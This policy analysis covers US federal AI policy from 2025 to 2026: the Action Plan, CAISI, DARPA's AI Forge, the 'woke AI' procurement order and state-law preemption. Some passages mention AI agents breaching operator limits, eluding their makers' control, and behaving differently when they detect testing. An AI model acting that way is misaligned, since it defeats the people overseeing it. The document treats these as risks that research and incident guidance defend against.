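The case that advocates influenced the plan is strongest on interpretability. IFP had suggested that defence agencies might fund the research, arguing that the military had its own reasons to want reliable systems. The plan put DARPA in charge and gave the same reason. IFP had also wanted the AI Safety Institute to track what both American and foreign models can do, which became one of CAISI's tasks. IAPS had asked for a single federal contact for developers, and CAISI took on that role too. The plan less closely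 matches IAPS's proposal to track flaws in AI systems through existing databases. Under the plan, agencies are to share known AI vulnerabilities with companies through existing channels.

All of these have other plausible explanations. The military had wanted explainable and robust AI for years, and DARPA had been funding research on explainable AI since 2017. The government had also listed explainability as a topic in its February request for comments, before any group had replied.

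Some of the staff already held these views. Dean Ball, one of the main drafters, had opposed the California bill SB 1047 before joining the White House science office. But in October 2024 Ball also co-wrote a *Time* article with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns about loss of control, calling on frontier developers to disclose more about their models' abilities and safety plans. Ball therefore knew about the subject before any filings arrived. If advocates helped shape the staff's views, they did so well before the consultation, through public argument and personal contact.

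Companies also wanted much of it. OpenAI's filing had proposed a voluntary partnership that would give AI companies a "front door" to the federal government, perhaps through a reimagined AI Safety Institute. CAISI's role as the industry's main point of contact fits OpenAI's request at least as well as it fits IAPS's.

The plan also continued earlier policy in several ways. In 2024 the Republican-led House Science, Space, and Technology Committee passed a bill to authorise a centre much like CAISI, and that December a bipartisan House task force recommended advancing AI evaluations. The committee passed a bill on DNA screening standards in both 2024 and 2025. Biden's science office wrote screening requirements for federally funded buyers in 2024, and Trump ordered a revision in May 2025. The hackathon also had a precedent in the public test of chatbots that the Biden White House supported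 at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023.

The filings may still have had an effect, but nearly all the requests that made it into the plan had another backer, such as the military, a large company or a committee of Congress. The plan generally left out requests that only advocates were making. The filings probably helped most with the institute's survival, which was in real doubt in March 2025, though the companies whose models it tested were also asking for it to be kept.

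### What the plan left out, and the reactions

The plan contains no moratorium, licence, off-switch or ban on superintelligence, so FLI and ControlAI got none of their main requests. The Center for AI Policy did not get the third-party audits it asked for, and ARI did not get required safeguards for government contractors or protection for whistleblowers. The plan also omits MIRI's proposal to coordinate with China, which it treats almost entirely as a rival.

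The incident provisions cover how agencies and infrastructure operators should respond when an AI system fails or comes under attack. They do not require developers to report incidents at all, whereas FLI wanted mandatory reporting within 72 hours.

The plan also did not adopt the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's suggestion to refocus the institute on export enforcement. It assigns that enforcement to other parts of the Commerce Department and to intelligence officials.

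ARI, IAPS and the Institute for Law & AI welcomed the testing and research provisions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that campaigns on privacy and consumer protection, condemned the plan. The groups cared about different parts of it. Besides the research programme, the plan contains a review of the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations, to make sure that they do not "unduly burden AI innovation", and a proposal to limit some federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules. A group whose main fear is an uncontrollable model might accept those measures in exchange for better testing, but a privacy group would gain much less from that exchange.

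*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a paper from the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, listed interpretability among the "high-stakes gaps" in the administration's plan, where the federal government might need to do more. The plan had a heading on interpretability, but it came with no budget, and progress under it was slow.

### What agencies had done by late 2026

Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, was the witness at the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's hearing on January 14, 2026. By then, other parts of the plan were getting money. The committee reported up to $100 million from NSF for remotely operated, AI-enabled laboratories, and $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia for open-source AI models for science. On interpretability, evaluations and biosecurity, the hearing charter summarised the plan's recommendations and cited bills the committee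 had already passed, but listed no new spending. The charter was a briefing for members, not an audit, so it may have missed some work.

It did miss DARPA's programme, AI Forge, which was holding a workshop that same month. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university researchers, quotes the sentence in the plan that called for the programme. DARPA developed the research problems with eight frontier AI companies and the AI chiefs of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and it also talked to the people who wrote the plan. DARPA lists no safety nonprofit among the participants.

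Still, the problems would be familiar to anyone who follows AI safety research. One is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model behaves well in training but fails badly in a new situation because it learned the wrong lesson. Another is how to contain an AI agent that may be untrustworthy because its learned goals may differ from its operator's. DARPA also wants evaluations that still work when a capable agent realises it is being tested. By November 2026, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the second round of problems included controlling AI systems that do research and development on their own.

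This programme is probably the best evidence that translating safety proposals into the administration's terms works. The drafters justified it entirely by military need, yet it covers loss of control in some detail. It is not good evidence that the March filings had any effect, because the companies at the workshop employ many people who work on the same problems.

The programme is small, though. In *AI Forge Program*, a request for information from June 1, 2026, DARPA anticipated several university projects a year, each costing $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. The first round had a cap of $1.5 million per project, excluding computing costs, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Five projects at that cap would total $7.5 million, whereas the Human Genome Project, IFP's point of comparison, cost roughly $3 billion.

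Nearly 130 universities responded to the call, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*. The call also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers post, as *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. But in August 2026, 13 months after the plan came out, GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, listed no active projects. The national laboratories, where IAPS had wanted new research centres, are not eligible to take part.

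Progress on some of the other provisions is harder to establish. The national research plan was supposed to prioritize interpretability, control and robustness, but the only step towards it in the committee's charter is an April 2025 request for public comment, three months before the Action Plan. The charter does not mention the hackathon. It is also unclear whether any agency has written the DNA screening requirement, or whether CAISI holds its twice-yearly meetings.

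NIST lists several pieces of work on evaluations, including a paper on the statistics of testing language models, another on monitoring models after release, and a research consortium with six task groups. It also lists an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support testing when agencies obtain AI through a shared federal platform. That agreement comes closest to the plan's recommendation to help agencies run their own evaluations. On November 24, 2026, CAISI released a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). The draft is open for public comment until February 22, 2027.

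The centre's published assessments in 2026 included DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models that anyone can download. In May it signed new testing agreements with American developers. It then stopped publishing evaluation reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Without those reports, outsiders can't easily tell what the centre looks for in American models or what it finds.

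CAISI also has a small budget. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, ABC News reported. Officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The plan had urged federal agencies, including CAISI, to recruit leading AI researchers, which must be difficult on that budget and without a permanent head.

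Control of the centre has also been moving towards the White House. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, and in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report in The Information. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and money. Both are possible, but more money would not help outsiders much if the findings stayed secret.

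NIST's work on incident response has gone further than the plan's wording suggested. The agency held a workshop on May 14, 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings in November. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) traces the work to the Action Plan. The findings cover unintended actions by AI systems as well as attacks on them.

In October, the centre and two security agencies had issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without anyone's instruction, takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits or security measures. The agencies advise developers to watch for such behaviour, stop it, and check their containment before restarting the agent.

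Few people would have predicted this from the plan, or from a centre that was supposed to focus on demonstrable risks. The most likely explanation is that the risk had been demonstrated by then. ABC News describes alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, which came before Trump asked companies in September to police themselves. One of the ten practices is to notify the government of an incident. FLI had wanted a legal duty to do so, but for now companies are free to ignore the advice.

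## The order against "woke AI" in federal procurement

On July 23, 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out, Trump signed an order governing which large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) federal agencies may buy. The order addressed political slant. Unlike the plan's safety provisions, it put duties on AI developers, through their contracts with agencies. That March, ARI had suggested using contracts in much the same way to require safeguards against weapons of mass destruction.

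### The order's text

In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump argued that Americans will rely on AI to learn and get information, so ideological bias in a model can distort what they find out. His main target was "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). He described three failures without naming the products. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first matches Google's Gemini, and Google paused that feature in February 2024 and apologised.

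Agency heads may now buy only LLMs developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

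The neutrality principle bars developers only from intentionally slanting a model, and Trump told the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation), its specifications or its test results. A company could arguably sell a model with a declared point of view. But DEI is the only dogma Trump named, which makes it hard to read the rule as neutral between left and right.

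The order binds executive departments, military departments, independent agencies and wholly government-owned corporations. It applies to private companies only as vendors, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. Each new LLM contract must require the vendor to comply with the principles. If a vendor breaches them and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency may end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. Agencies must also revise existing contracts where practicable, and the budget office can make exceptions for national security systems.

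### What vendors must disclose

Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restated both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI". Vought told agencies to ask every LLM vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document (a model, system or data card), instructions for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Most large developers already publish the first three.

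An agency may ask for much more if it wants extra assurance, for instance because the public will use the model. Vought's longer list includes system prompts, the kinds of output that safety filters block, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and the methods and results of bias tests. It also covers any training done abroad and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. Vought says agencies should avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

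The deadlines apply to agencies, so a vendor has to disclose when it bids. Agencies had to include the terms in any solicitation issued after December 11 and had until March 11, 2026 to rewrite their purchasing policies. They should amend existing contracts before extending them. The guidance expires after two years unless the director renews it.

### A chatbot for the Energy Department

Suppose a small software company wants to sell the Department of Energy a chatbot, built on another company's model, that answers homeowners' questions about insulation and heating. The department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to its contracting officers, sets out what would happen.

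Before inviting bids, the office that wants the chatbot assesses its likely impact, including on privacy and civil rights. The company's bid must include a plan for testing for and reducing bias, and documentation of the model and its data. If asked, the company must also explain how it modified the underlying model and how the changes are likely to affect the chatbot's behaviour.

Once it has the contract, the company must run bias tests. In a "prompt-pair" test, it might ask the chatbot to argue for heat-pump subsidies and then against them, and compare the two answers. It must recheck compliance every year and give advance notice of changes likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety.

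If officials decide that the chatbot consistently favours one side, they can send the company a written notice. The company then has a set period to correct the problem at its own expense. If it fails, the department can withhold payment, switch off some functions, record the failure in the company's performance history or seek to end the contract. Trump's order requires contracts to charge the vendor for removing the chatbot, but the department's clause does not mention those costs.

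The clause is stricter than Trump's order about unintended slant. The order bars developers from intentionally adding a slant, but the department's clause requires the company to "ensure" that default answers do not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. A slant that came from the training data could therefore breach the contract, even if nobody intended it. Our small company did not train the model and may not know the slant is there.

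### Softer and firmer rules in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) had the most trouble writing its rule. Its March draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. In June, the GSA changed this to require contractors to ensure compliance and removed the reference to DEI.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an industry group, objected that companies operating other firms' models cannot generally "guarantee model neutrality" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, a data company with large government contracts, asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule.

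The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. But the government may run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause apparently doesn't define, and may suspend a model at any time.

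The Pentagon kept the original principles. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered officials to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make objectivity a primary criterion for buying AI. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes the order and a critic who called the deadline unrealistic. According to Harper (2026), *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, the department's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent out template contract language on October 20 and reminded buyers that they had to comply with the White House directives. He let each part of the military adapt the wording to its own purchases.

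Coverage of these rules mentions no agency ending a contract over a model's politics. Their effect so far seems to be paperwork and any changes companies made in advance to avoid trouble.

### The responses

Safety advocates said little about the order, and there appears to be no public statement on it from the Future of Life Institute, MIRI, ControlAI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund or the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They most likely thought it was outside their concern, since it does not deal with weapons or loss of control, but none of them seems to have said so. They may also have preferred not to risk goodwill in a dispute about DEI on the day the Action Plan adopted some of their testing and research proposals.

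No safety group appears to have praised the order as a precedent for disclosing how developers instruct their models, either, although there was a decent case for doing so. Outsiders need system prompts and test results to check a developer's claims. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, came closest to making that case. She wanted tougher checks and complained that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and does too little about existing contracts.

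Civil liberties groups mostly saw the policy as government pressure on what models say. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Upturn jointly objected to the principles in GSA's draft clause. After GSA softened the clause, EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, said that testing for bias was reasonable but that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought the final version left less room for "political weaponization", though some remained. Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025) raised the broader worry that other governments would follow with their own demands.

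Others thought the demand was impossible to verify. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. The free-market R Street Institute called neutrality a worthy goal that does not translate into easily enforced policy. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) concluded that true political neutrality in AI is impossible and offered eight techniques for approximating it.

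The conservative magazine City Journal defended the order, arguing that every AI company has already built a set of values into its models, so the only question is which values. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks models were neutral before July 2025, but it makes neutrality harder to define, because by the same logic the government's preferred values are one more set. City Journal also wrote that many people consider Anthropic's AI the most left-wing.

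### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

David Sacks had also accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. In an October 2025 public statement, Dario Amodei cited outside studies to deny that the company's models were uniquely biased. On November 13, Anthropic published its own test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025).

The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair approached the same topic from opposing political sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the two answers on three measures. The main one, even-handedness, was whether the model gave both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would do badly. The other two were how often a model acknowledged opposing views and how often it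 refused to help.

| Model | Ran with its system prompt? | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | No | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Yes | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | Yes | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Yes | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | No | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Yes | 66% | 31% | 9% |

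The dashes mark results that Anthropic showed only in charts. The company regarded the top four models as about equal on even-handedness.

Anthropic used one of its own models to grade its models and their rivals, which is an obvious problem. Crude favouritism seems unlikely, because the grader put two competitors ahead of both Claude models. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and it agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But agreement between graders does not show that they are right, since two models using the same instructions may make the same mistakes.

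A subtler problem is that Anthropic decided what a good answer looks like, trained Claude towards it, and then scored every model against it. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers in which one was bland and didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs down. Both positions are defensible, so Llama's very low score partly reflects a choice about what counts as bias.

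The set-up may also have helped Claude. Anthropic had recently added instructions on political balance to Claude's system prompt, and it acknowledged that system prompts can appreciably change the results. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Gemini still came first, but GPT-5's five-point deficit to Claude is weak evidence that it is more biased in ordinary use.

The test also covers only one reply to one short prompt, and its three measures don't measure whether the answers are true. A model could score well by making equally thorough and equally false cases for both sides. The test is therefore of little use for judging truth-seeking, the first of the order's two principles.

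*Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by the AI testing software company Promptfoo, asked models to rate their agreement with political statements on a seven-point scale. It found all the popular models left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 and Grok closest to neutral. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because a model can lean left in its ratings and still argue both sides fairly. A vendor could therefore pass one reasonable test of neutrality and fail another.

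The Decoder thought Anthropic's test was probably a response to the order, and took Claude's training to respect "traditional values and institutions" as a sign of political adjustment. The timing of the publication supports the first claim, but the second is weaker because Anthropic says it has trained Claude on such traits since early 2024. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) had to be corrected on this question. The evidence for the 2024 date is mainly Anthropic's own account.

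By April 2026, newer Claude models scored 95% and 96%, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), and the company was bringing in three outside groups for a broader review. In *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, published in the conservative Daily Signal, Lucas (2026) objected that the groups had received significant left-leaning money. Anthropic replied that the institutions it works with have funding and affiliations from across the political spectrum.

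### Whether the order helped

The administration had a legitimate complaint. Gemini drew the Founding Fathers as people of other races, probably because a developer's well-meant correction was applied in cases where it made no sense. Safety researchers worry about the same kind of failure where the stakes are higher. Trump was also right that users should be able to see the judgments a developer deliberately builds into a model. A rule against hidden steering could also be useful against a company that secretly trained a model to serve its own interests, though the phrase "partisan or ideological" might not cover that case.

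The order's remedy was much less useful than its complaint. Agencies may ask for system prompts and test results, but the guidance does not require them to publish what they receive. A vendor can pass a prompt-pair test by training its model to give balanced-looking answers, without anyone learning why the model leaned one way. Finding out would take interpretability research, which the order does not mention. The undefined ban on ideological content also gives companies a reason to guess what officials dislike, and a future administration could use the same power against conservative views.

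There is little evidence that the order changed how models behave. Anthropic had been reporting bias tests on its models since February 2025, five months before Trump signed the order. By November its models' scores were already so near the top of the scale that they could not show much improvement, and they have hardly moved since. The order probably improved disclosure a little and did some harm by giving officials a vague power over models' output.

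The part of GSA's clause most useful for safety got little attention. A contractor must tell the government within seven days if a change to a model materially weakens its safety guardrails, according to Will. It must also report material violations of the clause within 72 hours, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The notices are private and come only from companies that sell to the government, but the requirements are binding. GSA still has to put the clause through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, and has not set a date.

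## The fight over barring state AI laws

Most safety groups stayed quiet about the order on "woke AI", but several fought hard against federal preemption of state AI laws. This was their clearest outright opposition to Trump's AI policy. Between May 2025 and December 2026, the administration and its allies in Congress repeatedly tried to override state laws, but Congress passed none of their proposals. The safety groups were part of a much larger alliance, and most of their allies cared about issues other than AI safety.

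### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It offered no federal safety rules in their place. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the bill without knowing it contained the clause, and said afterwards that she would have voted no.

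The budget bill suited the ban's supporters because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. But Senate rules restrict such bills to provisions that affect the federal budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband money. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), worth about $42 billion, pays states to extend high-speed internet. Under Cruz's later version, a state that wanted a share of $500 million in new BEAD money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. Opponents argued that the wording also put states' existing BEAD money at risk, which would have made the condition much harder to refuse.

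ARI, Encode and child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media lobbied against the clause. Dario Amodei also opposed it in a New York Times article, calling a ten-year ban too blunt. But he wanted a federal transparency standard that could later supersede state laws, so Anthropic was open from the start to trading state laws for a federal standard.

Republican opposition probably mattered more. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders. They said they supported the bill and American AI dominance, but not a provision that took away their power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the provision would undo child-protection measures Texas had just passed, and that the legislature would not meet again for two years. Senator Josh Hawley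 of Missouri wanted the whole provision removed.

Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, including certain protections for children online and for performers' voices and likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the deal almost at once. According to Woolf, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and others had complained angrily to her office. In the early hours of July 1, Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed an amendment to remove the clause, and the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1.

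That tally makes the clause look less popular than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove it once he was going to lose. The real margin was narrow, because Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and four of them could defeat the clause if every Democrat opposed it. Woolf names Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as rebels, and Blackburn was the fourth. Conservative populists seem to have persuaded her, and the arguments that got the most attention were about children and states' rights. Safety groups helped organise the opposition, but there is little sign that fear of catastrophic risk decided the vote.

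### The executive order

The administration revived the idea three weeks later in its AI Action Plan, which told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective. The plan promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this a more limited version of preemption, which is fair because the plan put some grants at risk without barring any state laws.

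*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that in November, Republicans in Congress were again "shopping language" to stop states enforcing AI laws. This time they wanted to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On December 2, a coalition that included Transparency International U.S. (2025) wrote to oppose any federal preemption, arguing that it would threaten AI company whistleblowers and the state safeguards those whistleblowers had helped to bring about. At about the same time, House leaders gave up on using the defence bill to block state AI laws.

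Trump acted alone on December 11. His order, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave instructions to five sets of officials:

- The attorney general was to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary was to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose access to BEAD money for purposes other than building networks, as far as federal law allows.
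- Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that had no such law or agreed not to enforce it while they received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers.

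The order names only one state law, Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. But it also told the commerce secretary to look for laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and it told the FCC to consider replacing state disclosure rules. Disclosure rules were the main thing safety advocates had won from the states. California had enacted a frontier safety law, SB 53, that September. The state has passed more AI laws since 2016 than any other, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

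Trump also promised that his proposals to Congress would not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

### Missed deadlines and few rulings

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, argued within days, and the order's results so far mostly support him. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found in June that the Commerce Department had published neither its list nor the broadband conditions, both due in March. The FCC's deadline is counted from the list's publication, so the countdown had not started. The order also gave the AI and crypto czar a role in nearly every step, and David Sacks apparently left that post in March, when the deadlines passed.

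On July 1 the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The task force had one possible success. Colorado's law put disclosure and prevention duties on companies that make or use AI for decisions such as mortgage lending, college admissions and hiring. Elon Musk's xAI sued over it on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) joined the case on April 24, arguing that the law would force models to produce false results. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on notice to consumers. EPIC complained that the new version drops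 important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit may well have hurried the change, but Governor Jared Polis had doubted the original since signing it in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it.

Other challenges have gone badly for xAI. In September a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, mainly because the company had waited three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a court also refused to block California's law on disclosing training data. The company has appealed both decisions. Both were private suits, and the Minnesota case rests on free speech rather than preemption. No court appears to have ruled on the administration's claim that existing federal law overrides state AI laws.

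Trump's order does not seem to have deterred states from regulating AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law, about a week after the order, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law requiring audits. Six months after the order, states were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### Fifty rulebooks or none

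People can support preemption without opposing AI safety. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so if California requires a change in training, people in Texas get the changed model too, though they had no vote on the law. Trump's order complained that state laws sometimes reach beyond state borders in this way, and that fifty sets of rules are hardest on start-ups. If so, state regulation helps the large companies that its supporters distrust. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, from a coalition of preemption supporters, likewise argues that large firms can absorb the cost of complying but small ones cannot, which reduces competition.

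Supporters of barring state AI laws argue that the United States could lose an AI race with China, and that a single state should not be able to slow the whole country down. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, warned Congress about "parochial, unneighborly" state laws that stall AI development for all Americans. The administration also regards AI development as a matter of foreign policy and national security, which the Constitution largely leaves to the federal government. Some safety advocates agree with part of this. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that only the federal government has the expertise and resources for the serious regulation that advanced AI may soon need.

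The complaint about small firms is valid against Colorado's original law, which affected many ordinary employers and lenders. It is much weaker against the frontier safety laws, because California's and New York's put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Bullock describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical, so the largest developers faced three similar rulebooks rather than fifty. Publishing a safety plan also seems unlikely to make such a company lose its lead over China, though a stricter future law might.

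The advocates' best reply was that there was no federal rulebook. Congress had passed no general AI safety law, the Action Plan put no duties on developers, and procurement rules applied only to companies that sold to the government. Just Security cites nearly 100 state measures across 38 states as evidence that legislators found existing law inadequate. States became the only source of binding rules on catastrophic risk for private AI development in general, but none of those rules existed yet when the Senate voted in July 2025. The advocates were mostly defending states' chance to enact such laws, and three large states then did so.

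Still, the state laws passed so far are modest. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones safety document, and that the state cannot realistically demand more. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors an incentive to be lenient. Anyone who thinks the risks are severe has reason to want better laws, and only Congress could provide much of the improvement.

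### What Washington offered in return

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* to bar states from regulating AI development, from penalising developers for what other people do with their models, and from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. Under this proposal, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, control over where data centres go, and rules for their own use of AI.

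In exchange, Congress would require some protections for children on AI services. On frontier models, the White House asked only that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand them and plan for any concerns. It opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI. Safety advocates who accepted this would have given up the California and New York frontier laws, and the chance to pass others, without getting any binding duty on frontier developers in return.

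Two days earlier, Blackburn had released a rival draft, the Trump America AI Act. It would also override at least some state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Alston & Bird, a law firm, found that the draft generally followed the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability. Blackburn also wanted to repeal Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Although she had blocked the moratorium, she was evidently willing to preempt states in exchange for other policies she wanted, and the same was probably true of many of the 99 senators.

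The draft Great American AI Act, published on June 4 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered safety advocates far more. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire federally licensed auditors to check them twice a year. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 15 days and imminent dangers within 24 hours. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. CAISI would get $100 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Action Plan, published a year earlier, had omitted some of the advocates' requests, including outside audits and mandatory incident reports.

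In exchange, the bill would impose a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said in a Q&A that the bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. CAISI's authority would also end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

### Who would trade

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, and argued that without a law the executive branch would keep improvising case by case. He would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports with stronger federal rules on the same subjects and leaves other state laws alone. He is well placed to judge the AI safety community's views and believes, though not from a survey, that an overwhelming majority would support a bill that clearly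 did this, or at least stay neutral.

Bullock still thought the June draft would do more harm than good, because of the word "specifically". Courts have often judged a state law by its effect rather than its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may do. By the same reasoning, a state rule about how chatbots talk to children could be struck down if a company can comply only by changing how it trains the model. Bullock expected the draft to override existing state laws, including a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, but he worried most about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. He also wanted clearer powers to act on a bad audit, and protection for whistleblowers who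 report serious dangers that break no law.

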